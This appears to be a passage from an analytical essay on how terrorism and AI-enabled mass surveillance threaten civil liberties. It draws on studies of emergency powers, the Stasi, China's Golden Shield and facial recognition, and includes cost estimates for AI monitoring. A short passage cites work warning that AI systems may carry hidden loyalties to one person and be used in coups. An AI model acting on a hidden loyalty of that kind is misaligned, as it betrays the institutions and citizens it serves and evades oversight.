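France's experience shows that emergency powers can be used against people who have nothing to do with terrorism. The government declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and officials used it to keep activists away from protests against a labour law, according to the Green European Journal's *When Security Means Silence* (2017). The article also criticises France's legal definition of terrorism, which can cover theft or property damage if the aim is to "seriously" disturb public order through intimidation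 or terror, because the meaning of "seriously" is unclear. In June 2017 France's Constitutional Council struck down the power that officials had used to ban people from protest areas. The emergency ended that November, but a new law kept narrower versions of several other powers, including house searches and limits on suspects' movements.

### Sudden emergencies and slow changes

In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that sudden emergencies are the main way terrorism damages democracy, because a leader who wants to end democracy can usually find or invent an excuse. The standard example of such an emergency is the Reichstag fire of February 1933, after which Germany's president suspended key articles of the constitution and the Nazis began to seize full power. But Huq argues that the Nazis already planned to crush the opposition, and he points to growing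 evidence that they started the fire themselves. He makes a similar point about Türkiye, where President Erdoğan purged or detained 2,745 judges after the failed coup of 2016 but had begun smaller purges earlier.

Huq worries more about gradual changes to the state. After an attack, a government might let an agency read private messages without asking a judge or keeping a record. A later government could then use the same power against journalists and opponents. These changes are hard to reverse because the agencies that benefit have good access to politicians and will lobby against reversal. Officials also know that an attack can help them gain new powers. When American law enforcement failed to win easier access to encrypted phones, a senior intelligence lawyer privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack in which encryption had demonstrably hindered the authorities.

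Huq also thinks fear of terrorism helps populists who claim that they alone represent the people and that opposition is illegitimate. He presents all of this as tentative hypotheses. They fit some cases well, but a handful of cases can't show how often terrorism weakens democracy.

### How much do rights decline after attacks?

Dreher and his co-authors tried to measure the effect across countries. Their explanation for it is a simple model of what citizens want. Let *h* be the level of human rights, H(*h*) the value a citizen gets from them, and *s* how secure the citizen feels. The citizen's preferred level of rights is where

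H′(*h*) = −∂*s*/∂*h*

The left side is the benefit of a little more freedom, and the right side is the security that the citizen believes they would lose by having it. An attack makes this loss seem larger, so the citizen prefers fewer rights, and a government that depends on such citizens for support can respect fewer rights without losing power. Only perceived security matters in this model, so a measure can be popular even if it doesn't make anyone safer.

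Dreher and colleagues tested the idea with data from 111 countries. Their main measure was a score from 0 to 8 for how well governments avoid torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and killings outside the law. The average score was 5.2. Holding constant the previous year's score, population, income, legal tradition and degree of democracy, each attack lowered the expected score by 0.0034, each suicide attack by 0.038 and each death by 0.0009. If these effects added up, it would take about 300 ordinary attacks or 26 suicide attacks to lower a country's score by one point.

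A broader index of civil liberties also fell, but by even less. The researchers found no effect on a separate index covering political participation, free speech, religion, movement and workers' rights. So attacks seem to have made governments treat prisoners and suspects worse without doing measurable harm to elections or free speech. The published version, *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers, 2010), describes the decline in basic rights as significant but not dramatic.

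Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because governments that torture people may provoke attacks. The figures in the 2007 version show the same general decline, with attacks making low scores more likely and high scores less likely. They don't support its additional conclusion that attacks improve rights in countries where rights start out poor.

Later work does find a difference between democracies and authoritarian countries. *Assessing the effect of international terrorism on civil liberties* (Adam and Tsavou, 2024) used data from 1972 to 2018 and accounted for how each country's liberties were already changing before an attack. Civil liberties were lower in democracies for one to eight years after an international attack, but higher in authoritarian countries two to ten years afterwards. Free countries have more liberty to lose, which may explain part of the difference.

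Older democracies seem to cope better with terrorism. Hunter (2016), in *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights*, studied 48 democracies from 1971 to 2007 and found that terrorism weakened both civil liberties and political rights. In Jagwire's *A study in terror*, Hunter says the effect tended to be less drastic in consolidated democracies, where democratic government is well established.

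*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that terrorist attacks made states of emergency more likely in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, and that governments generally became substantially more repressive after declaring one. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This doesn't prove that emergencies backfire, since governments tend to declare them when they expect more violence, but it offers little evidence that they prevent attacks. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) found that attacks there were more likely to lead to repression where the constitution gave the government more discretion in an emergency. Limits written in advance may therefore help restrain repression, even under fairly authoritarian governments.

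### What frightened people will accept

Attacks usually change public opinion only slightly. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. Terrorism was associated with more hostility towards outsiders, more conservative views and more support for the government, but the average effects were small. The well-known surge of trust in government after an attack may also be less common than it seems. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) found that much of the European evidence came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris.

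People don't seem to get used to terrorism. *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?*, by Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez, analysed 837 estimates from Western democracies, about a fifth of them from randomised experiments, and found no clear decline in the effects on political attitudes over two decades. The London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019 increased support for restrictive security policies by similar amounts.

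The reaction to any one attack fades, though it can take months. In monthly surveys for the British Election Study, people still felt more at risk four months after the London bombings of July 2005. After the smaller attacks at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, most of the extra worry was gone within about a month. These surveys measured fear, which may fade faster or slower than support for new police powers.

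The Covid-19 pandemic provides evidence about a much deadlier threat. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected around 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in worry about health, a fairly ordinary difference between people, raised willingness to sacrifice civil liberties by 68–83% of the gap between the average Chinese and American citizen. In every country, people with less money or education and members of disadvantaged racial groups were less willing to give up rights. An earlier version of the study (2020) found that the link between perceived risk and willingness to give up liberties stayed roughly constant as the pandemic went on. This suggests that people might want their freedoms back once they felt safe, but not simply because time had passed.

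Information can also make people more protective of their rights. *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 8,206 people in five Western democracies. Participants who were told how China and South Korea had restricted liberties to contain the virus became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them permanently.

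### Decades of terrorism without dictatorship

Many democracies have lived with terrorism for decades and stayed broadly liberal. Britain faced the Irish Republican Army, Spain the Basque group ETA, Italy the Red Brigades and West Germany the Red Army Faction. Free government can also survive widespread fear of terrorism. *Fighting Terrorism*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, cites a 2017 survey in which 88% of people in France and 74% in the United States named ISIS as the top security threat to their country. Both countries still hold competitive elections.

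These countries restricted some freedoms at times. From 1971 to 1975 the authorities in Northern Ireland imprisoned nearly 2,000 people without trial, and from 1973 judges there tried many terrorism cases without a jury. But the British and Spanish governments eventually improved their human rights records. Dreher and colleagues attribute this to voters realising that repression and violence were each leading to more of the other. In their model, this means voters changed their minds about how much protecting rights reduces security.

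Uruguay is an exception. It was one of Latin America's most stable democracies when the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, began a campaign of kidnapping and killing in the 1960s. The government ordered the army to defeat them, and by the end of 1972 it largely had. But in June 1973 the president and the army closed parliament, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until 1985. This fits Huq's concern that the institutions a state builds against terrorists can outlast them.

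Even the successes involved attacks far smaller than the ones Bostrom and Torres fear. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people in three decades. An attack that killed a million would be more than 300 times as deadly as September 11. The results of the cross-country studies can't be extrapolated to that scale. At 0.0009 points per death, a million deaths would lower a country's score by 900 points, which is impossible on an eight-point scale.

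Covid-19 is a closer comparison by death toll, having killed more than a million people in the United States alone. Many democracies confined people to their homes and closed schools, then lifted nearly all these restrictions within about three years. This is fairly good evidence that emergency powers can lapse even after that many deaths. But vaccines and past infections made the virus less dangerous, and no enemy was trying to start the next pandemic.

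Most of the groups that democracies outlasted also wanted something a government could negotiate over. Britain negotiated with Irish republicans, and the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended most of the violence. A government couldn't make a deal like that with people who want mass death for its own sake, and arresting one of them wouldn't stop others acting independently. If such attacks continued, the government would have no obvious point at which to give up its emergency powers.

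## What does AI change about state surveillance?

A government that holds on to emergency powers still needs people to use them, but AI removes most of the limit this puts on surveillance. Phone networks, cameras and card payments have recorded people's lives automatically for decades, so collecting the information needs few people. Before AI, though, someone had to read the messages and watch the footage, and no state could hire enough people to do that for a whole population.

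### How many people did the Stasi need?

East Germany came closer than most states to watching everybody by hand. Its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff on October 31, 1989, according to Gieseke's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*. It also had about 189,000 informers, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). In a country of 16 million, that was one employee for every 176 people and one informer for every 85. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million employees and 4 million informers.

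These numbers made "total surveillance" of East German society possible, as the Stasi archive (BStU) claims, only in a loose sense. About half of the Stasi's full-time staff did operational work. In the 1980s, only 15% of the staff were the officers at the core of its political policing, or roughly one for every 1,200 people, and another 22% were guards. Watching one person round the clock takes about five full-time workers, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes up about 1,800 of them. Watching all 16 million East Germans would have taken about 80 million people.

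Machines did little to reduce the Stasi's need for staff to inspect mail, because a person still had to decide whether a letter mattered. According to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek, Stasi staff in postal uniforms filtered all the country's letters at 15 sorting offices and inspected all international mail more closely. In the 1970s the mail department increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, but its staff still grew by 41.5% between 1979 and 1983, and it had 2,192 officers by October 1989.

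Even East Germany, a dictatorship that gave surveillance a very high priority, was running short of people and money for it by 1983. The Stasi's total staff had more than doubled between 1968 and 1982. In January 1983 its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a near-freeze on new posts, citing the weak economy and the small number of young people coming of age. Gieseke finds that growth slowed from about 4% a year to less than 2%, and stopped only in 1987.

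### How can software do the reading?

Older software could search for a keyword or match a face, but it couldn't follow a conversation. Current models can turn a phone call into text, translate it, summarise it and pick out names and places. Other models can describe what is happening in a video. An officer could then ask in ordinary language for everyone who complained about the governor last week and later met someone from a particular trade union.

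Bullock and colleagues point out that officials now usually look at camera footage after someone has reported a crime. AI could analyse the same footage continuously. The models would make mistakes, especially with jokes, slang and poor recordings, but a state could screen everything with a cheap model, check whatever it flagged with a better one, and have a person review only what was left.

Officers would then spend their time checking alarms. Suppose the software raised one false alarm per resident per year, and an officer needed ten minutes to dismiss it. A country of 16 million would need about 1,500 officers to dismiss them all. If the false alarms came weekly, it would need about 77,000, nearly as many people as the whole Stasi employed. So AI removes the staffing limit only if it is fairly accurate.

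A former Stasi officer, quoted in *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014), said of modern mass data collection that "for us, this would have been a dream come true". He thought that all intelligence services want information about every citizen. Roland Jahn, who ran the Stasi archive, objected that the Stasi had existed to keep one party in power. That difference in purpose is important, but the same software would work for either kind of government.

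### What would it cost to watch everyone?

Bostrom calculated that his High-tech Panopticon could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP if it cost $140 per person per year. He offered the $140 figure as a threshold and did not estimate what such a system would cost in 2019.

For 7.7 billion people, the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That is 1.2% of 2019 world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), or 0.8% at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom's claim that the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP is therefore right only at purchasing power parity. Market rates seem fairer for chips and software, which cost much the same everywhere, and at those rates the price per person would have to fall from about $140 to about $114 for the claim to hold.

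Google's prices are one documented example of what the AI analysis alone costs. In July 2025 Google began selling a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for $0.10 per million tokens of text, images or video and $0.30 per million tokens of audio. (A token is a small chunk of data, such as part of a word.) Google's system used 32 tokens for each second of sound and either 66 or 258 for each video frame, depending on picture quality.

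The estimates below assume 8.3 billion people, a world GDP of $120 trillion at market rates, no bulk discount and almost no written output from the model. The first two rows assume one frame per second and continuous sound, 24 hours a day.

| What the model analyses | Cost per person per year | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All video and sound, at normal picture quality | $1,120 | 7.7% |
| All video and sound, at low picture quality | $510 | 3.5% |
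| One low-quality frame every ten seconds and four hours of sound a day | $71 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 words of text a day (about 27,000 tokens) | $1 | Less than 0.01% |

Watching everyone continuously at this price would still cost several times Bostrom's threshold. But prices for a given level of ability have been falling, and another tenfold drop would reduce the figure in the second row to $51. A government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers and avoid the seller's profit margin.

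Text is already extremely cheap for AI to read. Reading 20,000 words a day from each of 16 million people would cost about $16 million a year, as much as 320 officials paid $50,000 each. The estimates leave out cameras, networks, storage and the officers who respond to alarms, so a complete Panopticon would cost more. However, most adults already buy and carry a phone with a camera and microphone.

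A single country may be able to afford this much more easily than the whole world could. The $510 system would cost about 0.6% of GDP in the United States, where GDP per person is about $90,000, but about 3.6% in China, where it is about $14,000. Bostrom also thought that at $140 the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime and so reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. If so, a government might want it even if it didn't fear mass destruction.

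### Joining separate records

A tax office, a hospital and a phone company each know a little about a person, and linking their records shows much more. Suppose one person in 100 drives a certain model of car, one in 100 was in a certain district last Tuesday, and one in 100 bought a certain chemical. In a country of 60 million, each fact is true of 600,000 people. If the three facts are independent, all three are true of only about 60 people.

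Officials could already link a person's records across tidy databases. AI models make it easier to link messy records, because they can match different spellings of a name or find an address in a scanned letter. Investigations that were once worth the work only for a serious suspect could become routine for everyone.

Some of the data comes from private companies. In his Foundation for American Innovation essays, Hammond argues that liberal constitutions have mostly shifted intrusive monitoring to competing private firms rather than preventing it. These firms include data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. A report for the US director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, observed that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices. Smartphones made such tracking possible without force, and agencies could buy some of the data.

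Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* calls for closing this "data broker loophole". Progress has been uneven. In autumn 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of precise location data, according to *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026), from the daily news digest Crow's Nest.

### Predicting who will act

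Preventive policing also requires the state to guess who is planning a crime. A typical system learns which facts about people were associated with past offences, then uses them to score everyone else. Its accuracy is limited by the past cases available, and police have records of thousands of burglars but of very few people who tried to kill millions.

China has already combined linked records with prediction in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined an app connected to a police system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The system flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. Such signals flag many innocent people, but a government that wants to intimidate a whole population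 may accept that.

Democracies are also interested in predicting crime. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying whether official data could help predict which convicted people would go on to kill. The ministry said the project was only research.

### Perfect enforcement

Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to lead governments to enforce existing laws more strictly and to monitor more kinds of behaviour. Stricter enforcement may not be good for the rule of law, even though the rule of law depends on enforcement, because legislators often write a rule knowing that the police will ignore most minor breaches.

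Suppose the fine for a traffic offence is $200 and the police catch one offence in 100, so drivers pay an average of $2 per offence. If cameras catch every offence, the average rises a hundredfold to $200 without any change in the law. To keep the average at $2, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $2.

Bullock and colleagues give the example of a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and the police can judge when it is dangerous. The software made every rolling stop visible to the regulator, which insisted on full compliance. The paper suggests that applying the same standard to human drivers would seem draconian.

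The paper says the software had learned from human driving data not to stop completely, but Tesla's recall notice describes a deliberate feature that worked only below 5.6 miles per hour and under certain other conditions. The regulator was therefore objecting to a rule that engineers had written. The case is still a good example of how a tolerated breach can become forbidden once it is automated, though a company can update its cars far more easily than a government can make millions of people stop completely.

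Strict enforcement can also be selective. If nearly everybody breaks some minor rule and the state has a record of it, officials can choose an opponent and then look for an offence. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could allow governments to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale. That would be the opposite of the rule of law, even if every defendant had broken a rule.

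Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit in automatic enforcement, which could expose bad or outdated laws and push legislators to repair them. This is plausible in a democracy, where voters who were fined every week would soon complain. People under a government that doesn't need their votes would have less chance of changing the rules.

### Officials who might refuse or leak

Human staff can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. When Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's Stasi, tried to stop the agency growing in 1983, he warned that such a large staff made it less secure.

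The Stasi chose its staff carefully, and Gieseke reports that 81% of them were members of the ruling party in 1987. This careful selection didn't save the regime. On November 9, 1989, a crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer in charge of passport control there that night, couldn't get clear instructions from his superiors and opened the gate. When citizens occupied Stasi offices that December, the staff offered no violent resistance.

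More recently, several South Korean commanders refused orders after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something much worse.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They are particularly worried about systems that obey one person instead of an institution, and about hidden loyalties that a developer might build into a system that appears to serve everyone. A surveillance system with a hidden loyalty could pass information to someone with no legal right to it.

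AI could also help rulers watch the officials who remain. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American government between 1817 and 1905. They found that when politicians had trouble monitoring distant officials, the state stayed small and relied on networks of trust. The bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made monitoring easier. With AI, a ruler might be able to check every message an official sends, which would make leaking much riskier.

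This danger is still mostly in the future, because surveillance systems still need engineers, technicians and police, any of whom might refuse to help. Replacing these people with AI would also prevent some abuses, such as officers looking up former partners. Forethought adds that AI systems could be easier to audit than people, because they automatically record what they do. But those records protect citizens only if someone independent of the ruler can read them.

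### Hiding from the watchers

Citizens can also use AI to make their activities harder to track. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" between these efforts and the state's attempts to make people's activities easier to see and record. AI could help someone create false identities, complicated financial arrangements or new ways to communicate. Even people with nothing to hide might become harder to track if billions of AI agents were acting for their users.

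Earlier technologies also helped both governments and people trying to evade them. Electronic payments made the economy more visible to governments and helped shrink black markets in countries such as India. Cryptocurrencies then gave people new ways to launder money, even though many cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly.

Citizens may struggle to flood the state with fake activity, because generating text with AI costs more than reading it. At Google's 2025 prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost four times as much to write a token as to read one, so if both sides used it, citizens would spend $4 on decoy messages for every $1 the state spent reading them. Flooding works better against the people who check alarms. In a country of 16 million, one convincing decoy per person per week could keep those 77,000 officers busy.

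Hiding in the street is harder still. Crow's Nest says researchers have tricked licence-plate readers made by the American company Flock by wrapping a car in specially designed patterns. But according to the headline of the report it links to, this worked only with the windows covered, and people can easily notice a strangely patterned car. Encryption protects the content of a message much better, though not from software that has broken into the phone.

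The state can also restrict the tools people use to avoid surveillance. Hammond notes that in 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules that would require companies to verify chatbot users and put their models through security reviews. Citizens have a better chance of avoiding surveillance where they can freely use encryption and open-weight models, so hiding may be hardest for the people with the most reason to do it.

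### What governments use now

Most surveillance systems that governments have disclosed check faces or licence plates against a list, which is far simpler than understanding everything people say and do. Secret agencies may well have more advanced systems, so public information probably understates what is in use.

Chinese police use large camera networks and, in Xinjiang, have used linked records to choose people for investigation. Rules in force since June 2025 stop companies from making facial recognition the only way to verify identity when another method exists, but still allow cameras in public places when public security requires them. China launched a national digital identity service for the internet in July 2025. The government calls the service voluntary, but it could make online activity easier to connect to a real person.

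More ambitious uses are harder to confirm. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people labelled "high-risk". The request is good evidence that somebody wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone built one.

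**The United States.** In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified records more freely, with the stated aim of reducing waste and fraud. In April, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the data company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose people to deport and track them. Since December 2025, a federal rule has allowed border officers to photograph all foreigners entering and leaving the country.

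Local governments disagree about Flock's cameras, which record passing vehicles. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) notes that the executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying the cameras. It also links to a report by 404 Media that an intelligence centre in Orange County had warned police to look for suspicious behaviour among people who opposed Flock at council meetings. The police department in Normal, Illinois, was still testing drones that fly to emergency calls.

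British police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. A trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and led to one false match and no direct arrests, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026).

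London's Metropolitan Police plan to expand their use of live facial recognition. They intend to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, with permanent ones on Oxford Street in December, and to use drones more. Their commissioner, Mark Rowley, says policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep up with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). UK immigration officers have their own rules for live facial recognition, which cover watchlists and accuracy (McConvey, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*, 2026).

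A law specific to police facial recognition is still only planned. In November the Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The campaign group Big Brother Watch had wanted the police to stop using the cameras until Parliament passed a law.

### Selling surveillance abroad

Governments that can't build AI surveillance systems can buy them. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found that Chinese companies supplied the technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. About half of advanced democracies used it, a larger share than among closed autocracies. The count is old and doesn't distinguish between a few airport cameras and a system for tracking dissidents.

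Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The imports from China coincided with declines in the quality of institutions, but unrest might have caused both.

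Companies in democracies also supply surveillance technology to authoritarian governments. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had for years sold technology that helped build China's surveillance system. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International traced Pakistan's national internet firewall to the Chinese company Geedge Networks and found that American and French companies had supplied parts of the system. Pakistan also has a phone interception system that uses German technology and can monitor at least four million phones at a time.

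No agency could employ enough people to listen to four million phones, but it might not need them if an AI model transcribes and summarises the calls. Export controls could restrict the interception equipment, but a government that already has it can download an open-weight model to process the calls.

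## Does mass surveillance make free states less free, and does it stop attacks?

AI is making mass surveillance affordable, but a free country should also ask what it would lose by watching everyone and how many attacks it would stop. Critics argue that surveillance may make people afraid to read or say certain things, strengthen rulers who are already authoritarian, and turn liberal states into illiberal ones. Each claim needs its own evidence. The third is the hardest to test, and it describes what would be the worst outcome for a free country.

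### What people stopped reading in 2013

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed NSA surveillance programmes that had been running for years, so researchers could compare how people behaved before and after the public knew about them. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, made this comparison using monthly traffic from January 2012 to August 2014 to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

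Average monthly views fell by about 19% after June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. An average can't show whether traffic dropped suddenly or was already declining, so Penney also fitted the equation

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + ε

Here *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the disclosures, β₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards and ε is random error. The sudden change was a loss of about 995,000 views, a third of the May total.

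The page on Hamas had a large influence on the results because its traffic soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney excluded it, the sudden drop remained but shrank to 24%, and the trend changed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding that page.

Everyone could hear about the disclosures, so there was no true control group. Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month, so surveillance could explain a drop of roughly 10 percentage points. However, traffic to 25 articles about security agencies and related subjects, which readers had less reason to avoid, did not fall significantly. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, in which case some of the drop was a return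 to normal.

Penney cites a similar but smaller result from Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, who found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), which suggests mild caution.

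There is reasonable evidence that people read less about sensitive subjects when they think the government is watching. The studies don't measure what people say in public or whether they join a protest. But people often explore an unpopular idea in private before they defend it openly, so less reading could eventually lead to less dissent.

### Trust where the Stasi had more informers

Evidence of longer-lasting damage comes from East Germany, where the number of Stasi informers per resident varied from place to place. Simply comparing these places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) therefore compares areas on either side of the borders between the Stasi's administrative districts. Neighbouring areas could have similar residents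 but quite different numbers of informers, because they fell under different district offices.

Lichter and colleagues found that denser spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after Germany reunified in 1990, as well as lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The economic effects are plausible, since people who distrust strangers may hesitate to lend to them, hire them or start a business with them. The study's main weakness is that districts with more informers may have differed in other ways, such as how local party leaders managed the economy.

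Cameras and software might not do the same damage. A Stasi informer could be a colleague or a close friend, and many East Germans later found out from their files who had betrayed them. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) compared the two kinds of surveillance in a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to people's trust in each other and to the regime's legitimacy. AI surveillance might therefore silence people without making them suspect their neighbours, which would make the surveillance easier for a government to maintain.

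### Surveillance and repression in China

Dictators have trouble finding out who opposes them, because people who fear punishment hide their views. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance eases this problem. A ruler who can't identify committed opponents has to keep everybody fairly content, for example with welfare and public services. Once the ruler can identify them, locking them up takes fewer resources than keeping everybody content.

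Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Some counties got the system earlier than others, so Xu could compare how much repression changed in counties with and without it.

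The first test covered about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Counties with a completed system spent 4–12% more on public security than they would have otherwise, depending on the statistical method. A later phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Those counties each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, against an average of 0.13, which Xu describes as almost a doubling. Welfare spending grew in counties with more surveillance, but by less than elsewhere.

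Some of the extra security spending may have paid for running the system. The prisoner figures are better evidence of repression, though they are small and include only cases that became known outside the police. Reverse causation seems unlikely, because past political arrests didn't predict which counties got the cameras. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the others had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that those still free had learned to hide.

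Reverse causation is a more serious problem for facial recognition, because Chinese police buy more of it after protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of unrest with police contracts and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A simple comparison could therefore wrongly suggest that facial recognition causes protests.

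To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They estimated how strongly protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places that had previously bought different amounts of facial recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, the effect of the weather was roughly

0.92 − 0.23 × (facial recognition already bought)

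A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition therefore cut the effect by a quarter (0.23 ÷ 0.92). The effect fell by about half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local government.

Although the weather was random, the AI purchases weren't, so police who bought more may also have become better at repression in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' career incentives, and none explained the result. However, the estimate is imprecise and relies on news reports of unrest, which China censors. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for the regime's stability.

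They also found that government spending on repression helped improve AI. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including software for ordinary businesses. This could create a cycle in which AI helps the regime stay in power and the regime's purchases improve the AI.

New technology also helps dissidents organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) includes this benefit in a mathematical model and finds that technology may still strengthen authoritarian control, because governments can use it to stop opponents before they mobilise. This agrees with the Chinese evidence, though neither rules out a backlash. In two survey experiments published in 2025, with over 2,000 respondents in total, support for digital surveillance in China fell when people knew that the state meant to monitor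 everyone and repress particular citizens. It fell most for intrusive measures.

### Do democracies that watch people become less free?

The Chinese studies are fairly good evidence that surveillance helps an existing dictatorship, but they can't show that it would turn a democracy into one. Many democracies use a lot of surveillance and have kept independent courts. Britain has millions of security cameras, and its judges still rule against the government. During the Covid-19 pandemic, South Korea traced infected people's contacts with phone records, card payments and camera footage. Yet its parliament overturned President Yoon's martial law within hours in December 2024, and its Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

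Democracies have also cut surveillance back. Xu observes that Western governments did so after the Snowden disclosures, while many authoritarian governments expanded their surveillance. The US Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

In countries where surveillance and democratic decline occur together, the decline may have come first. Poland's Law and Justice party began taking control of the country's constitutional court in 2015. Under its government, the security services later used Pegasus, software that breaks into phones, against opponents, including the head of the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. Surveillance didn't create the government's desire to weaken the courts. Despite the surveillance, the opposition won the 2023 election.

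A country can also keep its elections and courts while its police abuse surveillance. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. American democracy survived the FBI's abuses, but they still harmed the people it targeted. *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace* similarly notes that governments' use of digital technology for repression is not limited to authoritarian states.

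The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government watchdog, found no evidence in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that officials had intentionally misused the NSA's phone records. But it expected the collection to discourage sources from calling journalists and to make it harder for campaign groups to communicate confidentially with their members. It also warned that collecting records of the whole nation's calls shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens.

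The democracies that have coped well with surveillance are a biased sample, since strong courts probably make cameras safer to use. None of them has tried anything like Bostrom's Panopticon. Surveillance that made people afraid to organise could push a country out of Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor into despotism, but this is mostly theory. There is better evidence for the narrower worry that surveillance could help leaders who have already turned against the courts stay in power.

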